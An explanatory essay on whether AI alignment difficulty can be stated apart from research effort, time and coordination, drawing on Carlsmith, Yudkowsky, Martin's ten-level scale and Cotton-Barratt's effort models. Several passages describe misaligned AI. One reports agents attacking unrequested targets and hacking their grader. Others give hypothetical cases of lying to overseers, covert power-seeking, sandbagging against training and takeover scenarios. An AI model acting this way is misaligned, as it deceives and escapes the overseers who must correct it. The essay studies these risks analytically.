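# Whether the difficulty of AI alignment can be defined apart from research effort, time and coordination

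## The claim that alignment is hard, and the question it raises

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Many people who expect catastrophe from advanced AI say one reason is that alignment is hard. They often add that companies and governments are responding badly. These reasons may overlap, even though the first seems to concern engineering and the second society, because a society that would fail at the task in two years might manage it in fifty.

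### Alignment and the consequences of failure

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes this process for large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Engineers arrange billions of numbers, the model's weights, into a repetitive mathematical structure. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the weights over months while it processes trillions of words. The resulting model can be very capable, but nobody can read 500 billion numbers and work out what behaviour they will produce.

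Kraus was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training selects for good performance and leaves the system's eventual goals uncertain. They compare training with evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced humans who crave ice cream. Kraus objects that AI developers can stop training halfway, test the results and change course, while evolution had no engineer who could do this.

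Current AI systems have already acted in misaligned ways. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack into the program that graded their performance. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage.

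The step from damage to catastrophe depends on an argument about power. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown does harm without pursuing any goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that a system which plans in pursuit of objectives is different, because gaining and keeping power would help it with almost any objective. If the objectives were wrong and the system capable enough, it would work against the people trying to correct it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a standard method of training AI from human feedback, described the end state in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. He said AI systems would "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a person trying to stop the US military.

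Even if alignment fails, a takeover is not certain. Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could guard their model weights better, laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic, and cheap language models could monitor more capable ones for signs of malice. These replies concern what a misaligned system could do, not how hard it is to align one.

### The technical and the institutional premise

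Estimates of AI catastrophe therefore tend to have several parts. One part is the technical premise, the claim that alignment is hard. Another is the institutional premise, the claim that companies and governments will respond inadequately. Carlsmith's report sets the parts out one by one. Carlsmith considers the following six claims about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

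1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make plans, and that understand what power would do for them.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
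4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, on the scale of more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The third claim is the technical premise. The institutional premise is not a separate claim, but enters mainly through the fourth and fifth, which depend partly on whether anyone deploys a misaligned system and whether people then fail to correct it. Carlsmith's chapters on those two claims cover competition between developers, the number of actors involved and the effect of early warnings. In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all the claims are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

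MIRI's introduction to the subject also mixes claims about the technology with claims about what people know and do. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Four of their five key points concern the technology: capabilities do not stop at the human level, and a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, very likely the wrong ones, with lethal results. The fifth is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. So even this very pessimistic forecast depends on how much researchers know when they build the system, and governments can affect that.

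Some people in the industry have recently supported the institutional premise. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes a statement from that time in which Christiano said he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

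Christiano's risk estimates depend on how fast AI development proceeds. In the Toronto lecture, as Wells reports it, the risk of a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and lower, though still exceptionally high, if governments slow it sharply. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano puts the risk for a single year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues more generally that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and therefore rejects the comparison to a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

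Few would dispute that the risk of catastrophe depends on society. It is much less obvious whether the difficulty of alignment does too, and a short exchange from 2021 shows how easily people confuse risk with difficulty.

### The exchange of September 2021

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky held an online chat with invited guests about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system with a wide range of human-level cognitive abilities. MIRI published an edited transcript that labels guests "Anonymous" by default, so a reader cannot tell whether one guest or several asked the questions that follow.

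Yudkowsky was asked early on how he would reassign researchers if he could dictate their work. He said that he did not know, that the situation looked "incredibly grim", and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. A participant then asked whether the outlook was grim mainly because of technical difficulties or because of social and coordination ones, adding that both might have solutions.

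Yudkowsky replied, "Technical difficulties." He expected everybody to die even if the social situation were vastly better. He said a handful of coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later", and neither could a handful of major governments unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

The participant objected that this sounded like a large-scale coordination difficulty, since humanity as a whole cannot agree not to build the dangerous system. Yudkowsky answered that he had not been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world coordinated enough to shut down progress in its computing industry and make powerful computers only at one hidden base, but he said Earth was never going to do that. He concluded, "Relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination,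 we have a technical problem."

Yudkowsky was also asked whether the trouble was that a few coordinated projects could not build an AGI that served its users' interests, or that such an AGI would not stop the next group. He said they could not build it in time. An AGI able to stop the next group would have to be powerful and operate in a dangerous domain, and he said aligning such a system was too hard to do in the two years before the world ended.

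A participant then summarized the argument. The nearest competitor is at most *N* years behind the leader, where *N* is less than two. Building an aligned AGI takes longer than *N* years, even for a developer that already knows how to build an unaligned one. So at some point a competitor who does not care about safety builds an unaligned one. Yudkowsky did not dispute the summary and went on to describe how the technology might spread. The AI company DeepMind would get there first, and someone else would follow within a year or so. If that second group was Anthropic, it might hold back as well. After two years the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another, and he did not see how the world could survive after that.

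In a preface to the transcript, he wrote that he thought at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world. His pessimism about coordination concerned the later stage, when many more groups have the technology. He knew of no effective way to delay the next competitor by more than a couple of years, even in the best plausible case, and he added that no such delay would save anyone without progress on alignment itself.

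### One shortfall, two descriptions

The argument can be written with two quantities. Let *L* be the lead time, which is how long the leading developer can delay before a competitor reaches the same capability. Let *T* be the time the leader needs to get from being able to build an unaligned AGI to being able to build an aligned one. If the competitor is careless, the chat's prediction of disaster follows whenever

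*T* > *L*.

If alignment needed ten years (*T*) and the lead were two (*L*), the leader would fall eight years short. A discovery that cut *T* to one year would remove the shortfall, as would an agreement that extended *L* to twelve. Yudkowsky kept *L* within the range he thought plausible and saw the problem in *T*, while the participant who objected took *T* as given and saw the problem in *L*. Both were saying that alignment takes longer than the lead lasts, and nothing in their exchange suggests that they expected different events.

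They may still have disagreed about which quantity anyone could change, which matters to someone choosing what to work on. But that disagreement is about the prospects for treaties and research, and using the word "technical" does not settle it.

Other remarks in the chat are harder to fit into the inequality. Yudkowsky said that the world was waiting on a miracle "for alignment to be possible at all", even for a builder who prevents the technology from spreading and has two years to work. By a miracle he meant a development that his picture of the world did not predict. On one reading, researchers had no workable approach, and more years of the same work would have produced nothing. On another, the claim depends on the two-year limit. He added that even after a miracle the remaining work would take some minimum time, which again compares a duration with a deadline. Later, when a participant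 proposed a slow method in which humans would check each step, he objected both to the time it would take and to the method itself. He said that China would end the world with stolen code 50 years of ordinary research before the method was ready, and that the step that sped the method up would not faithfully preserve what humans had checked.

The same comparison of durations appears in the policy debate of late 2026, with different figures. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. This is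 nearly the same inequality as Yudkowsky's, but Lifland treats it as a case for diplomacy, while Yudkowsky treated it as a technical problem. Lead time is also less fixed than a single letter in the inequality suggests. Christiano told Patel that the leading laboratories' security is too weak for a safe delay, because there is a good chance that the delayed systems, or the techniques for building them, would leak or be stolen. A company that is years ahead in research might therefore have almost no lead time.

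### The question

Yudkowsky ended his answer to the objection by calling the problem technical "relative to" certain levels of coordination, which he specified. Most people who say that alignment is hard don't add such a qualification. The question is whether they need to, or whether the technical premise can be true or false without specifying how much research effort, time and coordination society provides.

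"Alignment is hard" might resemble "the house costs $400,000," which is true or false whoever the buyer is, or it might resemble "the house is too expensive," which is true or false only relative to a budget.

Four terms distinguish the possibilities. Absolute difficulty is difficulty stated without reference to what any society provides. Effort-relative difficulty is the chance of failure given a specified amount of time, labour, money, coordination, and access to the systems concerned. The required inputs are the combinations of time, labour, money, access and retries that would be enough for a solution, and the provided inputs are what society actually gives. In the 2021 chat, *T* is a required input and *L* is a provided one, and time is the only input specified.

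How difficulty is defined affects any estimate like Carlsmith's. Suppose a forecaster gives the technical premise a high probability because researchers will have only two years, and the institutional premise a high probability because governments will not secure more than two years. The same two-year limit has then raised both probabilities. If a treaty later extended that to ten years, the forecaster would have to revise the technical probability as well, even though nothing about the machines had changed.

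## Difficulty as a property of the problem alone

If alignment is hard in the absolute sense, some feature of the problem must make it hard no matter how many researchers or years society devotes to it. Four features are plausible candidates: whether a solution exists, how complex the finished solution is, what kind of technique is enough to solve the problem, and how the problem ranks against other problems.

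### Impossibility

Some writers think that aligning a superhuman system is like building a perpetual motion machine, which physics rules out no matter how much work goes into it. The most formal version of the argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the limits of computation.

Rice's theorem shows that, for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always report correctly whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which is easy to check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to alignment. Because alignment is a property of behaviour, no general test for it can exist.

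The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem in general. Suppose someone had a perfect test for alignment and wanted to know whether program *P* stops on input *x*.

1. Take a system *S* that is known to be aligned. Write a program *Q* that first runs *P* on *x* and, if that ever finishes, behaves exactly like *S*.
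2. If *P* stops, *Q* is aligned, because it behaves like *S*. If *P* never stops, *Q* never does anything.
3. Run the test on *Q*. If a program that does nothing counts as unaligned, a pass means that *P* stops and a fail means that it does not.

If a program that does nothing counts as aligned, the same proof works with a misaligned system in place of *S* and the results reversed. Either way, the test would solve the halting problem, so no such test can exist. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists several such consequences, including that no general method can verify that a robot's behaviour is ethical and legal while it is running.

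Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but think that provably aligned systems are possible. Developers can start with a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned and build systems only from those, so they don't have to judge arbitrary programs. Programmers already get around the halting problem this way. No method can determine for every program whether it stops, but a program that counts to ten and quits does stop. However, systems made only from proven parts might be much less capable than the ones companies train today.

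A system can also be aligned without anyone being able to prove it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to acknowledge that some systems would be safe even though the chosen formal framework contains no proof of their safety. Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle exhaustive checking would settle what it does. The check might take longer than the age of the universe, but the obstacle would then be the time required rather than strict impossibility.

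Few people who worry about catastrophe ask for proof of safety. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

The forum post *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show* explains Landry's argument that even an AI that started out aligned could not stay aligned. To stay aligned, an AI has to observe the effects of its actions, compare them with its goals and correct the errors. But its hardware has more side effects than it could ever track, because tracking them takes more hardware with side effects of its own. Over time, components whose side effects help to maintain or copy them become more common, as in evolution. Those components need different conditions from human bodies, including lethal temperatures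 and pressures, and the environment gradually changes to suit them. Landry estimates that this would cause extinction across the ecosystem in under 500 years.

A commenter replied that an aligned AI in control of the world would notice the danger and prevent it. The post's author answered that this assumes the kind of control Landry thinks is impossible. Incomplete control is sometimes enough, since engineers keep aircraft in the air without tracking every molecule. Landry therefore has to show that an AI could not have as much control as human survival requires. The post gives informal reasons for this but no proof.

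If an argument like Landry's succeeded, the time *T* needed to align an AGI would be infinite, and no lead time *L* could exceed it. Unless alignment is impossible, some combination of people, years and retries would be enough to achieve it. Discovering that it is impossible might still take effort, just as David Hilbert's programme to secure the foundations of mathematics had run for about thirty years before Gödel's theorem undermined it. Even if alignment were impossible, people could still avoid the catastrophe by not building the system.

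### The textbook from the future

Yudkowsky is pessimistic about alignment, but he does not think it is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that human scientists could solve it if they had 100 years and unlimited retries. He also thinks that if we had a textbook from 100 years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

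He draws a comparison with activation functions, which turn the input of each artificial neuron into its output. Training adjusts a network's weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The gradient for an early layer includes the product of the activation function's slopes at all later layers. For decades most networks used the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), whose slope is at most 1/4. Over ten layers, those slopes multiply to less than one in a million, so the early layers barely learn. The function that largely replaced it, ReLU, is just max(*x*, 0). Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so the product does not shrink. The field took decades to discover, test and adopt ReLU, even though anyone can now copy it in seconds.

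Finding a solution can be much harder than carrying it out. A six-digit code for a lock takes seconds to enter, but a thief may need up to a million tries to find it. If a wrong code set off a bomb, the right one would be just as short and easy to enter, but a thief who had to guess it would almost certainly die. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is like the lock with the bomb, because researchers must succeed on the first critical try.

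This makes complexity a poor measure of what pessimists mean by difficulty. Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on alignment, thinks the finished solution may be fairly simple. He could be wrong, since ReLU is a single example picked with hindsight, and some hard problems have very long solutions. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages. But if the textbook turned out to be long and complicated, that would add to the problems he describes.

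Even the six-month estimate depends on who has the book. Yudkowsky is imagining a civilization that already has data centres and people who know how to train neural networks. Isaac Newton, who had neither, could not have put the book to use in six months.

The essay *alignment is infinite* objects to the idea of a textbook that solves alignment, on the grounds that a civilization that keeps getting smarter will keep adopting new ways of thinking, and each may bring dangers that nobody could have studied in advance. A bright person in 1900, for example, could hardly have foreseen that the internet would need managing, let alone worked out how. On this view, the work of becoming smarter safely never ends, and future researchers would have to keep adding textbooks to an "infinite alignment library".

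The essay still treats many smaller problems as solvable. One is ending the present period of high risk from AI, and its author thinks there is probably a 100,000-word text that would do this. The text might explain how to copy human minds into computers, or it might persuade humanity to be much more careful. A textbook for building an alien AI that protects us from other AIs would be much harder to write, though the author guesses that it is possible. Yudkowsky's textbook is closest to this last example. The two writers disagree less than they seem to, because an endless task can contain finite ones, and an estimate of the risk of catastrophe over the next few decades depends mainly on those. But a text that works by persuading people to stop solves a coordination problem, so the complexity of "the solution" means little until someone specifies what the solution has to do.

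### Ten levels of technique

Another approach is to define difficulty by the kind of technique that would be sufficient, regardless of how long it would take to develop. Sammy Martin does this in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), which expands an informal scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Each level corresponds to a technique that would be sufficient to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world's strategic situation.

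| Level | What is enough | The situation at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | Models do the common-sense version of what they are told |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Models need training on human ratings in a wide range of situations |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Human ratings miss unusual cases, so an AI provides extra feedback |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | Models mislead unaided human judges, who need help to assess work beyond their ability |
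| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | Overseers need AI systems to invent better methods of oversight |
| 6 | Oversight with interpretability tools | Models can behave perfectly while deceiving their overseers, who must inspect their internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on potentially catastrophic systems | Models evade inspection too, but researchers can still contain and study them |
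| 8 | Theoretical understanding in advance | Capabilities jump so suddenly that experiments are useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | Nothing makes deep learning systems safe |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible |

A follow-up article, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), illustrates the levels. At levels 1 to 3, a model learns a slightly wrong goal and does not try to hide it. For example, a real AI system built to do research by itself tried to get around limits on its computer use because its objective included only finishing the research. At level 4 or 5, an imaginary assistant called Helper answers truthfully whenever someone could catch it lying. But when a user asks whether a policy will raise the budget deficit, which human experts cannot work out, Helper gives the false answer its overseer would like to hear.

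At level 6, a factory scheduler called Planner has the goal of gaining more computing power for itself. It produces excellent schedules while secretly studying the factory's network security, and it passes up small gains until it is sure of success. Inspecting its internal processes might expose Planner, but asking it better questions would not. At level 7, a chess system with a hidden goal of having pawns on the board makes deliberate mistakes elsewhere whenever training starts to weaken that goal, so training corrects the mistakes instead of the goal.

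The scale is ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 may be much larger than the step from 2 to 3. Martin ordered the techniques so that each one solves all the problems that earlier ones solve, and he does not claim to know how hard each will be to develop. He says interpretability might turn out to be easier to develop than scalable oversight, in which case a world at level 6 could need less research than one at level 4.

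The word "sufficient" is also ambiguous. Martin writes that at level 2 RLHF works "when done diligently", and according to the follow-up, ordinary cycles of testing and correction are appropriate at the lower levels if progress is not too fast for them. A careless company in a level 2 world might therefore still build a misaligned system. "RLHF is sufficient" could mean that some way of doing RLHF would work, or that RLHF as companies will actually do it would work. The first claim is about the technology, but it is weak because it places no limit on how many people give ratings or how expert and patient they are. The second is partly a prediction about companies. Martin seems to intend something in between, RLHF done well by a competent developer, which already assumes some level of effort. His formal definition of alignment difficulty explicitly includes effort, as the "degree of complexity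 and effort required" to make a system's behaviour conform to human values well enough to reduce the risk.

The 2024 article tries to say more exactly what fixes the level. It names three things:

- the architecture, such as a single large model or an agent made of several connected language models;
- the high impact tasks the system has to perform in order to reduce the overall risk from AI, which could include improving cyber defence or making vaccines that spread by themselves to counter bioweapons;
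- the amount and complexity of the feedback needed to make that architecture perform those tasks as intended.

Once the architecture, tasks, training data and feedback are specified, whether the system will behave as intended is, in the article's words, "a matter of logical necessity". This is the best argument so far for absolute difficulty. How fast the necessary feedback grows with the power of the task is a fact about machines and doesn't depend on how careful a civilization is.

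Social conditions still affect the difficulty of alignment through the choice of tasks. The article argues that people who expect alignment to be very difficult also worry more about what other developers will release, and so think an aligned AI would need to do something more powerful to make the world safe. An aligned AI might not need to do anything so powerful if every government had banned dangerous AI and could enforce the ban. If there were many careless developers, it might have to defend everyone against all of them, so the same technology would sit at a different level of the scale. Developers also choose the architecture, and the article suggests that agents made of several language models might be easier to align than a single opaque system because their reasoning is easier to follow.

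The difficulty level does not determine the resources needed either. According to the article, progress and verification require far more resources at higher levels. A commenter pointed out that AI systems could do some of the work, as they already do in Constitutional AI, so a more complex technique might take no more human effort. The reply conceded that the article's curve of required resources assumed no help from AI and was unrealistic in practice.

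### Comparison with other problems

Perhaps "hard" just means harder than most other problems. The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers to make this comparison in several surveys. It summarizes an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI system may pursue its stated objective literally and produce results nobody intended. It then asks, "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" Respondents choose one of five answers from "much easier" to "much harder".

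*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. Of those who answered the question about the alignment problem's difficulty, 36% said "harder" and 21% said "much harder". More than half also called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. About 15% of the people contacted took the survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so fewer than 2,778 people judged the difficulty. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon".

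Even when the same society faces two problems, their difficulty can be compared without naming a budget only if the ranking is the same for every budget. Suppose problem A takes 1,000 person-years of work that any number of people can share, while problem B takes a team of five people ten years and adding people does not help. A society that provides 1,000 people for two years will solve only A, while one that provides 20 people for 20 years will solve only B. The survey question includes neither a budget nor a criterion for solving the problem.

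The list of other problems also changes, as AI researchers solve some and take up new ones. Grace and colleagues found that respondents in 2022 rated Russell's problem as harder than respondents in 2016 had. The problem may have been the same in both years, and researchers may have either changed their minds about it or compared it with a different list.

Carlsmith's version of the technical premise more usefully compares the difficulty of building AI systems that do not seek power in unintended ways with the difficulty of building ones that do. The same developers choose between those two projects, so the difference in difficulty affects what they build. But a forecaster can infer little from that difference without some idea of how much extra time and money developers will spend to overcome it.

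### Difficult for whom?

Philosophers have asked whether a task can be difficult in itself or only for someone. In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford argues that an activity is difficult for a person if it demands sufficiently intense effort from them. The same sonata can be difficult for a student and easy for a virtuoso. Its complexity may explain why the student has to struggle, but on this account the difficulty consists in the effort.

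In *On Being Difficult*, Hasko von Kriegstein criticizes Bradford's account. One possible problem for any view based on effort is that guessing the code of a lock takes no effort, yet almost everyone who tried would fail. Difficulty might therefore have more to do with the chance of failure. It would still be relative, because the chance of failure depends on who is trying and how many guesses they get.

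Computer science comes closer to an absolute measure of difficulty. Any method that sorts 1,000 items by comparing them two at a time needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. This bound holds for every person and every machine, regardless of the resources they have. A laptop makes that many comparisons in a fraction of a second, while a person with a stack of exam papers might need a day or more. The bound specifies the work required, but calling that work difficult also involves a judgement about who has to do it.

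Aligning AI is a task for a whole civilization, whose effort consists of people, money and years. If difficulty is always difficulty for someone, then "alignment is hard" is incomplete until the speaker says roughly which civilization is trying and how hard. Most speakers presumably mean ours on its present course, which is reasonable but already includes a guess about how much effort society will make.

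### What an estimate can use

A forecaster can still use these ideas if the facts about the problem and the guesses about society stay apart. The ten-level scale makes this fairly easy. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that level *i* is the true one, with the tasks fixed in advance and "sufficient" taken to mean sufficient when done well. Let *rᵢ* be the probability that, if so, developers will have the technique in time and use it well. Then, if they build the system,

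*P*(failure) = *p*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *r*₂) + … + *p*₁₀(1 − *r*₁₀).

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 50% probability to difficulty levels 1 to 3, 40% to levels 4 to 7, 8% to levels 8 and 9, and 2% to level 10. If society's chances of success in those four groups are 95%, 50%, 5% and zero, the probability of failure is about 32%. With more time and better coordination, the chances might be 99%, 80%, 20% and zero, and the probability of failure would fall to about 17%, even though the forecaster's opinion of the technical problem hasn't changed.

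Only a policy that stops the system from being built can reduce the 2% that comes from impossibility. The complexity of the finished solution affects how long developers need once they know what to do. If Yudkowsky is right that this would take six months even with the textbook, a developer with a three-month lead would fail. To use a ranking like the one from the AI Impacts survey in the formula, the forecaster would first have to find out how often researchers solve problems of similar rank, and how many people and years that takes.

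## Difficulty as the amount of work a solution needs

People often measure the difficulty of ordinary projects by the work involved. An engineer might estimate that a bridge will take 400 person-years, or years of full-time work by one person. That estimate doesn't depend on how many people are available or when they have to finish. A similar figure for alignment would describe how much work is needed, regardless of how much is done, so it looks like a good measure of absolute difficulty, but nobody knows the figure even to within a factor of ten.

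### A threshold of unknown size

Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a way to reason about such figures in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He assumes that each problem has a difficulty *D*, measured in person-years, dollars or some other resource. Spending *D* solves the problem completely, and spending any less achieves nothing. Because nobody knows *D* beforehand, a forecaster assigns probabilities to its possible values.

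The model is meant for problems that people need to solve only once. Giving every child a laptop would be a huge task, but it repeats a familiar step, so planners could estimate the cost fairly well. Cotton-Barratt contrasts this with building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) and writing a concrete description of human values. Dividing such problems into parts may not make their difficulty easier to estimate, since a single part can contain nearly all of it.

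Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about the scale of *D*. The shape of the distribution then shouldn't depend on whether the forecaster counts in person-years or person-days. Only a power law meets that condition, so the probability density at *x* is proportional to *x*^−(1+*a*) for some number *a*, which has to be positive here. Researchers now spend an amount *E*₀ without success, which rules out every value of *D* up to *E*₀. The probability that *D* exceeds some larger amount *E* is the share of the remaining area that lies beyond *E*:

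*P*(*D* > *E*) = ∫ from *E* to ∞ of *x*^−(1+*a*) d*x* ÷ ∫ from *E*₀ to ∞ of *x*^−(1+*a*) d*x* = (*E*^−*a* / *a*) ÷ (*E*₀^−*a* / *a*) = (*E*₀/*E*)^*a*.

This is a Pareto distribution. If 10,000 person-years have gone by without a solution and *a* is 0.5, the chance that another 10,000 will be enough is 1 − (1/2)^0.5, or 29%. If *a* is 0.1, the chance is 7%. The median total effort needed is 40,000 person-years in the first case and about 10 million in the second. These estimates depend heavily on *a*, and we can't infer *a* from a long record of failure on one problem. Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate it from a broad class of problems that people had already solved.

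On this model, each doubling of effort has the same chance of success. A field that has spent 100 person-years and one that has spent 10,000 are equally likely to succeed in their next doubling, but the second field's doubling takes a hundred times as much work. The chance of success from one more person-year is roughly *a*/*E*, so it falls as total effort grows.

A reader asked why anyone should expect difficulties to follow a Pareto distribution, and whether any set of solved problems did. Cotton-Barratt replied that he hadn't really been defending the choice, and referred the reader to a longer justification by Fallenstein and Mennen. He had already noted two drawbacks of using this distribution. It implies that every problem has a solution, and that researchers have a real chance of finding it in the next minute, even when they can see they are nowhere near it.

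### A worked example

A simpler model needs only a lowest and a highest plausible value for *D*. Suppose a forecaster thinks that alignment will take between 10,000 and 10 million person-years, and considers each tenfold range within those limits equally likely. This distribution is log-uniform, meaning flat on a logarithmic scale. The limits are a factor of 1,000 apart, or three tenfold ranges, so the chance of success by a total effort of *E* person-years is

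log₁₀(*E*/10,000) / 3.

| Total effort in person-years | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% |
| 20,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 67% |
| 10,000,000 | 100% |

Each doubling of labour adds log₁₀(2)/3, or about 10 percentage points. The same amount of extra labour therefore adds less when more has already been done. Another 1,000 person-years add about 1.4 percentage points after the first 10,000, but only about 0.014 after the first million. Cotton-Barratt recommends this approximation when no tenfold range holds more than about 30% of the probability. The forecaster here is slightly more confident than that, since each tenfold range holds a third.

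The formula is a simple response curve, which gives the probability of solving alignment for each level of inputs provided. Labour is the only input it covers. The curve slopes gently because the forecaster doesn't know *D*, and someone who did would draw a vertical step instead.

After 100,000 person-years without a solution, only the two upper ranges remain, and the next doubling has a 15% chance of success. If a solution might not exist, Cotton-Barratt suggests multiplying the chance of success by the estimated probability that one does. If a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that alignment is impossible, then after a million person-years of failure, the remaining weight is 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.3, for alignment being possible but harder than that, and 0.1 for it being impossible. The probability of impossibility has risen to 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

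These updates assume that researchers would recognize a solution if they had one. Cotton-Barratt states this condition, which is harmless for most problems. Alignment may be an exception, because a system might pass every test and still fail on the first critical try, when it is too capable for anyone to correct the mistake. Developers could then stop well short of *D*, believing they had reached it.

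The log-uniform model can also be wrong near the smallest and largest possible amounts of work. If a project includes 1,000 person-years of routine work as well as a research problem of unknown size, it can't take less than 1,000, and the probability may be concentrated just above that. If researchers already know a slow method that takes 100,000 person-years, nobody would need to do more work than that, so the probability is concentrated at 100,000 instead.

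### Why a single estimate misleads

Replacing the distribution with one best guess loses the probability of success. In the worked example, the median is about 316,000 person-years, while the mean is about 1.45 million because the largest values pull it up. If society provides a million person-years, the distribution gives a 67% chance of success, but a forecaster would predict success from the median alone and failure from the mean alone.

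Relying on a single estimate of the work needed also exaggerates what extra effort can do. Suppose the world is on course to spend 250,000 person-years and a campaign would add 100,000. If the median is treated as the exact amount needed, the campaign turns certain failure into certain success. Under the full distribution, it raises the chance of success from 46.6% to 51.5%. That increase could still be well worth the money if the alternative is extinction, but the campaign probably won't decide the outcome.

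People who agree about the median can still disagree about whether alignment is hard, and which of them is more pessimistic can depend on how much work society provides. Suppose Ana is sure *D* lies between 200,000 and 500,000 person-years, while Ben accepts the wide range in the example. Both have a median of about 316,000. If society provides 100,000 person-years, Ana is certain of failure, while Ben sees a 33% chance of success. If it provides a million, Ana is certain of success, while Ben sees a 33% chance of failure.

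### One problem or many

Alignment may consist of many problems. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that whole research fields also tend to have logarithmic returns, as long as the difficulties of their problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and the harder problems aren't much more or less valuable than the easier ones. In his example, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers divide their effort equally among the unsolved problems. They have solved 16 problems after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000 units, and 81 after 2,000 units.

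Progress in such a field slows down but remains visible, though it may not make anyone safer. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields in which one discovery matters far more than the rest, and alignment might be one of them. If an AI system is safe only when researchers have solved all 100 problems, then a field that has solved 81 has many results but no safe system. Two people could agree on the results so far and still disagree completely about how much work remains.

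### When failure has two explanations

When a problem stays unsolved for a long time, it may be hard, or people may have been trying the wrong approaches. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), Nicholas Wu, an economist at Microsoft Research, models a solver who can't tell which is true. At any time, the solver can spend resources to think of a new approach, but some approaches will never work. On a valid approach, a breakthrough comes at random, sooner on average if the problem is easy. Until a breakthrough comes, the solver sees only that nothing has worked.

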